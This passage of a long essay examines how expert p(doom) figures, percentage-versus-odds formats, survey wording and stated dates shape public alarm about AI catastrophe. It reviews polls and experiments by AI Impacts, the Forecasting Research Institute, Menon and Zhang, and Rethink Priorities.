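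Giving any number may also change how people think. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people deciding whether to buy protection such as a warranty don't think about the probability of a breakdown unless someone provides it. They talk about peace of mind instead. A warning with no p(doom) might therefore alarm some readers more than one that gives a p(doom) of 5%, because seeing the number leads them to consider the 95% chance of no catastrophe.

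### The number as an anchor

A stated probability can also change what people believe. People's estimates tend to move toward a number or example they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert's p(doom) could therefore raise the estimates of people who started below it and lower those of people who started above it.

The closest thing to a test on AI is a set of informal polls by AI Impacts, the research group that runs the expert survey led by Grace. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the polls. AI Impacts recruited about 570 people in the United States through an online service and polled them over four rounds, with 500 people in the largest. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who ran the polls, call them "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

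Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. Across the polls, the median estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%.

In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates after reading, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In the small first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments shown under each argument in that round explain the difference. Estimates rose overall in the two rounds where AI Impacts says it removed the counterarguments.

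The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which is surprising because people who warn about AI often cite expert opinion. Its example of the probability experts put on human extinction was 5%. A commenter on the post suggested that people had started with higher numbers and moved towards the experts' figure. He also suspected that their starting numbers were higher than what they really believed.

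The suggestion is arithmetically possible. If everyone moved a tenth of the way from their own estimate towards 5%, someone at 50% would drop to 45.5% and someone at 1% would rise to 1.4%. A group mean of 24% would fall to 22.1%. If the experts' estimate given in the argument had been 40%, the same proportional shift would have raised the mean to 25.6%.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are simpler ones, such as chance. In the largest round, 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one. At the overall rates, about nine of them would raise their estimates and seven would lower them, so two or three different responses could move an argument several places in the ranking. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from bottom for raising estimates but third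 from top for being compelling, so the order of the other arguments doesn't deserve much trust.

Even if people did move towards 5%, they may have been reasoning well, because the experts' figure gives people with no special knowledge evidence about the risk. To show anchoring in the stricter sense, a researcher would need a number unrelated to the risk, such as the result of a random draw that participants watch before giving an estimate. The distinction hardly matters to a campaigner, since in either case an expert's 5% would reassure an audience that began at 24%.

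Anchoring may affect experts too. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports unusually high probabilities from people who work on AI risk. It suggests that some respondents might have been anchored by a forum discussion they were following. Knowing that the survey's author considered the risk high may also have influenced them, but both explanations are guesses.

### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

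Another unplanned result of the AI Impacts polls was that people who chose their probability from buttons marked with ranges gave substantially lower estimates, before reading any argument, than people who typed a number or moved a slider. Young attributes this to two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which drew attention to low answers and made them seem acceptable.

The slider made people change their estimates more often in both directions. That probably has little to do with persuasion, because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A researcher who counted every small movement as a change of mind would overestimate the arguments' influence.

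When a poll uses buttons, researchers also have to turn each range into a single number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the lowest value times the highest. For the button covering 5% to 25%, this gives √(5 × 25), or about 11%, which is also the median for the polls as a whole. Some of the people counted as answering 11% may have felt only that the risk was somewhere between 5% and 25%.

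### Percentages against odds

A much larger effect turned up by accident in a forecasting tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts on global risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, forecast dangers including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. For comparison, the Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of human extinction.

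At first the graduates answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed the same group ten known probabilities, most of them low, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The Institute then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

| Median estimate | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
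|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the new question cut the graduates' median for AI by a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the factor was 750,000. The different wordings that Grace and colleagues tried on AI researchers changed the median only from 5% to 10%.

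Argument had far less effect than this on the forecasters themselves. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that four months of discussion did not materially move either the experts or the superforecasters towards the other side. The two results come from different groups of people, so they don't show that the forecasters would have resisted a change of format.

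It is tempting to say that odds make people give lower answers than percentages do, but the Institute changed two things at once:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

The examples could account for the whole drop. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may want to give extinction a lower probability than that. The median answer for AI was below even the newborn's chance of becoming president. Examples like these may act as anchors, or they may show people for the first time how small a probability can be.

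The odds format could also explain it. Most people answer a percentage question with a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. A "1 in X" answer has no such minimum, and adding three zeros to X makes the probability a thousand times smaller. People also tend to see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the two formats bring different ranges of numbers to mind.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test the combinations missing from the table by showing some people the examples as percentages and asking others for odds without examples. New participants would also help, because the graduates had already answered once. One commenter on the Institute's announcement proposed a version of this test, with rare events written as percentages for one group and common events as odds for the other. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself,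 replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers and that a project on low-probability forecasts was under way. No published follow-up appears to have tested the missing combinations.

It is also unclear which answer is closer to what the graduates believed. Someone who put the chance of AI extinction at 2% would have far more reason to keep thinking about it than someone who put it at 1 in 30 million. Many of the graduates may have had no settled probability in mind and worked one out from whatever the question supplied, in which case neither median describes a belief they held before the survey.

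Stating a danger as odds can also make it look larger. *The Affect Heuristic* cites a 1997 finding by Kimihiko Yamagishi that people can judge a death rate of 1,286 in every 10,000 (12.86%) more dangerous than one of 24.14 in every 100. A common explanation is that readers picture the 1,286 dead and pay less attention to the 10,000.

The two results don't conflict, because Yamagishi's participants were reading a number, whereas the college graduates were producing one. His format also gave readers a large number of victims to picture, while a format like "1 in 20" always gives them just one.

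The frequency format is awkward for AI catastrophe. A disease that kills 5% of patients leaves 95 in every 100 alive, but with a 5% chance of extinction, either everyone survives or nobody does. Writing that chance as "500 in 10,000" leaves unclear what is being counted, and a careless reader might conclude that AI will kill one person in twenty. A writer could express the risk in lives by saying that a 5% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million, but the forecaster doesn't expect 400 million people to die.

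### The wording of expert surveys

Much of what the public hears about p(doom) comes from surveys of AI researchers, so any effect a survey question has on their answers could carry into the headlines. After Grace and colleagues published their 2023 survey, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from other researchers.

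Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He complained that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. He said that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

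His point about assumptions is sound wherever a headline reports a conditional probability as an unconditional one. But it does not apply equally to every question in the survey. The main extinction question is about "future AI advances", and respondents decide for themselves how far those advances will go.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions mention extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. The median was higher when the question named loss of control as the cause, so describing a mechanism may make people less sceptical, even though it gives them something definite to doubt.

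Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in travel insurance. People were willing to pay more for cover against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. A specific cause is easier to imagine, which may make it more frightening or make it seem more likely. If the AI researchers responded the same way, a survey that met van Erven's objection might produce higher numbers.

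Grace told Scientific American that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fuller defence. Half of the respondents answered a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Every respondent answered two kinds of question about outcomes as bad as extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10% for each of the four wordings. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure doesn't depend on respondents who were already worried before the survey.

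AI Impacts also considers whether "5%" really means something far smaller. It argues that a respondent whose true guess was 0.0001%, and who felt she had to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of them meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, and they would probably have noticed by now if they had been overstating the risk by a factor of thousands. AI Impacts notes that the effect seen in the college graduates' odds has "only been observed once" to its knowledge, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

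The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and later, as a group, 1 in 15 million. They evidently did arrive at 5%, strange as that seems. The agreement between the four wordings shows that the median stays about the same when the question is reworded, but all four asked for percentages, so it doesn't show what would happen in another format.

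The Institute's employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because AI researchers probably use percentages more carefully than the average graduate and people with settled views are less easily swayed. But a 600,000-fold effect could be much smaller among experts and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 100, the headline figure would be 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. AI Impacts could easily settle this by asking a random part of its next sample to answer in odds.

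Critics have also challenged the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent work with its expert panel. One question gave the panel three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In late 2025 a critic pointed out that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a working day, and household robots making coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no option of their own. A co-author of the study replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so slow progress also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

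The critic also correctly pointed out that the Institute had misreported a prediction as a probability. It had reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would pick that scenario when looking back from the end of 2030. A forecaster who is 51% sure that the share will be 30% and one who is 99% sure of it both answer "30%", so the answer isn't a probability. The Institute corrected its report that December.

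This dispute was about the speed of progress, not catastrophe, and nobody asked the question with different scenarios to see how much the answers would change. Still, a journalist who read the first version of the report would have printed a probability that the experts had never given.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have told randomly chosen people different values of p(doom) and then measured their concern. The AI Impacts polls come nearest, but only one of the arguments they tested included an expert probability. That probability never varied, and the people who saw it also read a different argument from everyone else. The Institute's survey did not randomize what people were told, and it asked how likely extinction is but not whether it worried them.

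An experiment could randomly split participants into five equal groups and give them all the same short warning about AI causing human extinction by 2100. Four groups would also read that a leading researcher puts the chance at 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%, with a different number for each group. The fifth would read no number. Everyone would then give their own probability, rate their worry, rank AI against other problems and say whether they support a particular law. Finally, those shown a number would try to recall it, because the answers of people who missed it can't show whether it affects concern.

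Asking people for their own p(doom) would show whether a small effect on worry comes from disbelief or from probability neglect. Suppose the group that reads 20% is no more worried than the group that reads 5%. If both groups give the same p(doom), the higher number didn't change what people believed. If the first group gives a much higher p(doom) but is still no more worried, that would support Loewenstein and colleagues' case for probability neglect.

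The sample would have to be large, since most of the theories predict a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two groups, a researcher needs nearly 1,600 people in each, or about 8,000 across all five groups. A study with 45 readers per group, as in the AI Impacts poll, would almost always miss an effect of that size.

Researchers would also need people's starting estimates, which are hard to measure. An expert's 5% should lower estimates in an audience like the one AI Impacts polled, whose mean was 24%. It should raise estimates among the college graduates, whose median for AI was 2%, and it would seem enormous to the same graduates after they had answered 1 in 30 million. Asking for starting estimates in percentages rather than odds could therefore change whether the same warning seems alarming or reassuring. Researchers could instead ask a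 separate random group that doesn't read the warning, so that the question doesn't give everyone else a number to compare it with.

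## Stated dates: whether a nearer threat causes more alarm

In the closest published test, which varied the year in which AI would take people's jobs, nearer years did not make people more worried. The theory that psychologists usually apply to distant events predicts that a warning of AI catastrophe by 2030 would alarm people more than the same warning for 2060, at least if readers believe the date.

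### Distance in time and in likelihood

According to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a 2010 review, people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Someone planning to move house in five years thinks about living by the sea, but in the week before the move she thinks about boxes and the van.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that an event can be distant in time, space, social connection or likelihood. An unlikely event can therefore feel remote even if it would happen tomorrow. Trope and Liberman argue that these distances affect one another, so an event that is far off in time tends to seem less likely too. A 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is near in time but remote in likelihood, and a 50% chance by 2100 is the reverse. Their theory doesn't specify how to weigh time against likelihood, so it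 can't predict which of these forecasts would feel closer.

Construal level theory predicts that a nearer date raises worry. A nearer date should make readers picture the catastrophe in more detail, and this should make them more afraid if fear comes largely from that mental picture, as Loewenstein and colleagues argue. The prediction for policy is less clear. Trope and Liberman hold that people think more about whether a goal is desirable when it is distant and whether it is practical when it is near. A reader might therefore support a strict AI law in principle when the danger is decades away, then notice its costs when the danger is close.

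The rival prediction is that readers won't believe a very near date. They have some reason not to, because any catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2060, so the earlier forecast can't be more likely. Suppose a reader gives a warning about 2030 a 10% chance of being right and a warning about 2060 a 40% chance. If she were certain of each, the 2030 warning would frighten her twice as much. If her alarm is her belief multiplied by that fear, it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the 2030 warning and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the 2060 warning. The 2030 warning would have to be more than four times as frightening to cause more alarm. But if she neglects probability, her disbelief matters less, and the 2030 warning causes more alarm relative to the 2060 warning than this calculation predicts.

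### "Every day" against "every year"

A writer can make a hazard feel closer without changing its date. In 2004, Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon reported that health risks felt nearer and more concrete when people read that they strike "every day" rather than "every year". The daily wording also made people more concerned and raised their sense of personal risk.

This is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. A common disease has new victims every day, but extinction would happen only once, so a writer could only divide up its probability. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is roughly 1 in 35,000 a day. The words "every day" might make the danger feel closer, but such a small number could easily reassure people more than the wording alarms them.

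### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of stated dates in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The texts said these job losses from "transformative AI" would come in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, a control, received no timeline.

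Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including limits on automation, funding for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the readers of all three texts, they found that these readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but did not differ in their policy preferences.

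UC Merced's own article on the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang's abstract rules out the first claim as a general result. The writer may have confused that claim with the pooled result, which compares people who read any timeline with people who saw none.

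The second claim does not show that distant dates are more alarming than near ones. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by d = 0.14 compared with the control group, and the 2026 text raised it by 0.08. With about 610 people in each group, only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference of 0.06 between them could easily be due to chance. To show that the 2060 text caused more alarm, Menon and Zhang would have to compare the 2060 and 2026 groups directly, and neither the abstract nor the university reports such a result.

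If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.16 between any two dates. It would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.3 but would probably have missed one of 0.1. So a nearer date probably didn't raise concern much more than a later one here, though it could have raised it slightly more. The pooled rise in concern can't be attributed to the dates, because the texts also told readers that experts expected AI to replace workers in all those professions.

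According to UC Merced, the researchers suggest that a forecast for 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. That is plausible, since participants given the 2026 text read that AI could replace nurses in under three years. But the experiment did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible, so this explanation remains a guess.

The dates also barely changed participants' own estimates of when automation would arrive. Those who read about AI's rapid progress gave somewhat earlier estimates, but the university says their views on timing were not meaningfully altered. The experiment is therefore a weak test of construal level theory, which is about how near an event *feels*. Someone who reads "2026" but still expects to lose her job in 2045 doesn't feel any closer to losing it. To test the theory, researchers would need a text that changes people's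 expectations, probably by giving reasons for the date.

The experiment also concerns job loss, and its results may not apply to catastrophe. Someone aged 50 in 2024 would be 86 in 2060, so the latest date hardly threatened her own job. She might care more about extinction in 2060, because it would kill her children. Most people can easily picture losing a job, so a near date adds less to their alarm. They may picture human extinction only vaguely, so a near date could add more, but they may also find it harder to believe. The date could therefore matter more or less for catastrophe than for job loss, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the date of an AI catastrophe.

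Researchers at the University of Zurich found that people worry more about AI's present risks than about future catastrophe. This does not show that a nearer date causes more alarm, because present risks such as discrimination differ from extinction in much more than timing.

A Cornell University trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), won't show whether a nearer date causes more alarm either, because none of its treatments changes a date. The researchers planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes them more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. They also planned to tell some participants that AI may benefit the owners of capital, and to begin some questions with a reminder about advances in AI. The survey was due to end in late June 2026, and the trial's registry entry showed no results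 as of October.

### The dates people already have in mind

Readers judge a stated date partly by what they already expect. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. After adjusting the results to represent the country, it estimated that 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty years.

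These figures are the shares of adults who considered extinction at least moderately likely, not the probabilities they assigned to it. The rise from 9% to 22% doesn't mean that distant dangers are more alarming, because the fifty-year window includes the ten-year one. If everyone answered consistently, 13% of adults considered extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years but not within ten. These people would disagree with a warning that named a nearer date only about the timing. Most other adults would have to be convinced that the danger is real.

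A YouGov poll from about the same time asked about extinction from AI without giving a time frame, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of those respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The two polls also used different answer options, so the missing time frame may explain only part of the gap between their results.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, an estimated 72% of people worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered all negative effects on their lives and society, not extinction specifically. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction within fifty years. One explanation Rethink Priorities offers is that job loss and similar harms are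 more concrete and easier to imagine, as construal level theory would predict. But people who expect more harm than good may have almost any harm in mind, including extinction, so the association may be stronger only because the question about harm was broader.

People who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely were also more supportive of a pause on some AI research, but the link between their estimates and support for regulation was not robust. These answers are more than three years old, and an association doesn't show that changing people's expectations would change their policy views.

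Rethink Priorities also asked people why they rejected a warning with no date. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which about 31% of respondents disagreed with the statement. Of those, 21.6% (about 7% of all respondents) wrote that AI was not a threat yet.

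The "not yet" responses covered very different dates. One respondent thought AI might become a concern in a few years, while another expected no extinction-level threat within the next century. A third couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was not close. A fourth recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

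The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people considered those problems more immediate. People clearly do cite a lack of urgency, but a nearer date would not necessarily persuade them. The person with the unreliable Siri might find a warning about 2030 ridiculous. Some people may also say the threat isn't urgent yet out of politeness, when they think it never will be.

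Rethink Priorities points out that a campaigner can make the problem urgent without predicting that AI will become dangerous soon. If safeguards against a danger in 2060 take twenty years to develop, work on them must begin by 2040. This argument sets an early deadline for action without predicting an early catastrophe, so it may avoid some of the disbelief.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked more directly about timing. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 adults said whether AI will lead to each of six developments and, if they thought it will, chose a period for when. The table shows four of the developments, with some of the periods combined.

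| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent AI beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

About two-thirds of Swedes who expected a major rise in unemployment thought it would happen within ten years, compared with only 28% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A warning about mass unemployment in the 2030s therefore matches what many people who expect it already think. Only about 3% of respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years, so very few would already share the timeline in a warning about losing control of AI by 2030.

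The "never" column overstates how many people think these events impossible. Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 30% chance of uncontrollable superintelligence would reasonably choose "will not" and be counted as "never". Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since more people expected AI beyond human control (33.9%) than AI that can do every job as well as humans (28.4%). Perhaps they could imagine AI that outwits humanity but can't do manual work such as cutting hair. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording about jobs made people more sceptical, because the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also gave much later dates when asked about occupations.

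The public also expects advanced AI later than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

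The three groups agreed much more closely about the near future. When the survey began, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median member of the public expected that to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and the other two groups expected about 3.5. The public's answers therefore imply that task length will double in about eight months and then take another decade to go from 3 hours to 8. People may not base their dates on how fast they think AI is improving, in which case telling them about recent progress might not bring those dates much closer.

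### How the question produces a date

The form of a survey question can also change the date given in a warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. In Grace and colleagues' survey, for example, answers to the fixed-date question put human-level AI 17 years later than answers to the fixed-probability question.

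Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, also put both kinds of question to the public. In May 2024 they asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, the ability to feel or perceive the world from its own point of view. Each person answered only one kind of question.

| Median answer | Public | AI researchers |
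|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year when the probability reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the probability reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

A journalist could report from these answers that the public sees either a 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 or a 90% chance by 2075. But when Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the median forecasts, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of question. Comparing medians could hide the disagreement at the high end, where the raw answers conflict most.

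Part of that disagreement probably comes from people who think the event may never happen. The public's median probability of "never" was 25%. Someone who gives that answer can't put the chance of the event above 75% by any date, so they can't truthfully name a year by which it is 90% likely. People given the fixed-probability version could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

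The problem would be worse for AI catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% can't name a year by which the probability reaches 10%, let alone 50%. She can answer a fixed-date question, for example with 1% by 2035 and 4% by 2100.

A campaigner can bring the date for human-level AI 17 years closer by choosing one of the two kinds of answer over the other. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests this might not alarm readers much more, since the dates it tested were up to 34 years apart and generally made no detectable difference. But the participants were thinking about jobs, and nobody appears to have tested the two versions of an expert forecast on the public.

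### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to make risks feel closer by having people write about them, rather than by changing a date. Participants answer questions about their lives in a web application, the As-If Machine, which uses language models to start a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. They then continue the story and can accept, change or reject short continuations that the system suggests.

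In the first experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so they can be read like Cohen's d.

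| Effect of the personal story | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel much closer, by almost the same amount, but they affected policy support far more for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. Familiarity may also matter, since the personal story about science funding raised support by 0.32 compared with the expert-written one among people who knew little about the topic, but had almost no effect on people who knew more. The second experiment also replaced the two policy questions with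 seven that were more detailed, so better measurement could explain some of the difference.

Menon and Zhang likewise cite earlier research finding that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase people's support for policies against it. Someone can feel that a danger is close and still think a proposed law is useless or too expensive.

The As-If Machine results are only indirect evidence about AI catastrophe. Neither experiment varied a date, and neither risk involved mass death. In the comparison with the expert-written story on science funding, the stories also differed in plot as well as in personalization. The expert-written story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, which might make readers grateful for research, while the personal one was about a delayed appointment, which might make them angry about cuts.

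The experiments suggest a way to separate the effect of a near date from the effect of detail. Researchers could give people either a bare forecast or a concrete story about how AI catastrophe would affect their own lives, and set each in either 2030 or 2060. If a near date alarms people only because it makes them picture the event in detail, changing the date should matter less to those who read the story, which already supplies that detail.

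## Uncertainty about whether, when and how bad

Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe may be unsure whether it will happen, when, and how much harm it would do. Warnings often address only one of these questions, and readers fill in the rest. For example, "between 2030 and 2069" gives a range of dates but no probability, so a reader could easily conclude that the catastrophe is coming and only the year is in doubt.

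### One forecast, four headlines

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe. If it does, she considers every year from 2030 to 2069 equally likely. Spread over those 40 years, the 20% comes to 0.5% a year, so the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2049 is 10%. A newspaper could report this in several ways:

| Headline | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "20% chance of AI catastrophe" | When it would happen |
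| "10% chance of AI catastrophe by the end of 2049" | The further 10% after 2049 |
| "AI catastrophe between 2030 and 2069" | The 80% chance that it never happens |
| "AI catastrophe around 2050" | The 80% chance that it never happens, and the 40-year spread |

The first two headlines are incomplete but true. The last two are true only if they include the words "if it happens", which a headline writer may well cut to save space.

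None of the four specifies how bad the catastrophe would be. If the forecaster means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and thinks such a catastrophe would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, then her probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. A reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction will think her probability of extinction is 20%.

Dropping the "if" also changes what someone should expect as the years go by. Suppose it is the start of 2050 and nothing has happened. Of the forecaster's 100 possible futures, the ten with a catastrophe before 2050 are ruled out. Ten of the remaining 90 contain a catastrophe, so her probability falls from 20% to 11.1%. A reader who believed the third headline still thinks the catastrophe is certain, but now expects it within the remaining 20 years. For that reader, the chance of it coming in 2050 is 1 in 20, up from 1 in 40 for 2030.

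| At the start of | Forecaster: chance it still happens | Forecaster: chance this year | Reader without the "if": chance this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 0.50% | 2.5% |
| 2040 | 15.8% | 0.53% | 3.3% |
| 2050 | 11.1% | 0.56% | 5% |
| 2060 | 5.9% | 0.59% | 10% |
| 2069 | 0.6% | 0.62% | 100% |

If a forecaster and a reader start with the same range of dates and learn nothing else about AI, the forecaster should gradually relax while the reader becomes more frightened every year.

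### A median year with a condition

The same mistake is easy to make with real forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this *if it happens*.

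The median expert's probability was 80%, and the median year was 2050. The Institute's text states the condition, but its heading leaves it out and gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI. Someone who reads only the heading would think the typical expert sees an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the answers imply a chance closer to 40% (0.8 × 50%).

The date for an even chance overall is later than 2050, the date for an even chance if the condition holds. The condition has an 80% chance of holding, so the conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it passes 62.5% at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, and the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. But leaving out the condition makes AGI look about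 seven years closer.

These forecasts concern a capability, and whether that capability would lead to a catastrophe is a separate question. A newspaper that cited them for the claim "AI catastrophe by 2050" would omit both the condition already attached to the forecasts and the condition that the capability leads to catastrophe, which people argue about most.

### "When, not if"

Some psychologists have moved the uncertainty from the event to its date, to see whether this makes people take it more seriously. Climate scientists usually give a range of outcomes for a fixed year. Lewandowsky and Ballard (2014), in a conference abstract called *When, not if*, use the example of a sea-level rise of 50 cm, give or take 20 cm, by a certain date. They suggest stating the rise as 50 cm and giving a range of dates for it instead, from as early as 2040 to as late as 2080.

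In *When, not if*, Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015) showed people statements and graphs about rising temperatures, rising seas, ocean acidification and shrinking Arctic sea ice. One group saw a range of possible outcomes at a fixed time, while the other saw a range of possible times for a fixed outcome. People who saw uncertain times thought the threat was more serious and were more likely to favour action against it.

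*Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) attributes the result to wishful thinking. Given a range of outcomes, people who want good news can settle on the mild ones. If the outcome is fixed but its timing is uncertain, they can only hope that it comes late.

In *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*, Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) describe two failed attempts to repeat the effect. The team included both of the original researchers. The first attempt recruited 513 people and used only temperature and sea level. Some participants read, for example, that temperatures would rise by 2.9 to 4.3 degrees Fahrenheit by 2065, and others that they would rise by 3.6 degrees between 2054 and 2083. Further groups saw smaller rises dated to around 2035. Neither the format nor the nearness of the date significantly affected how concerned people were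 or how certain they felt that the projections would come true.

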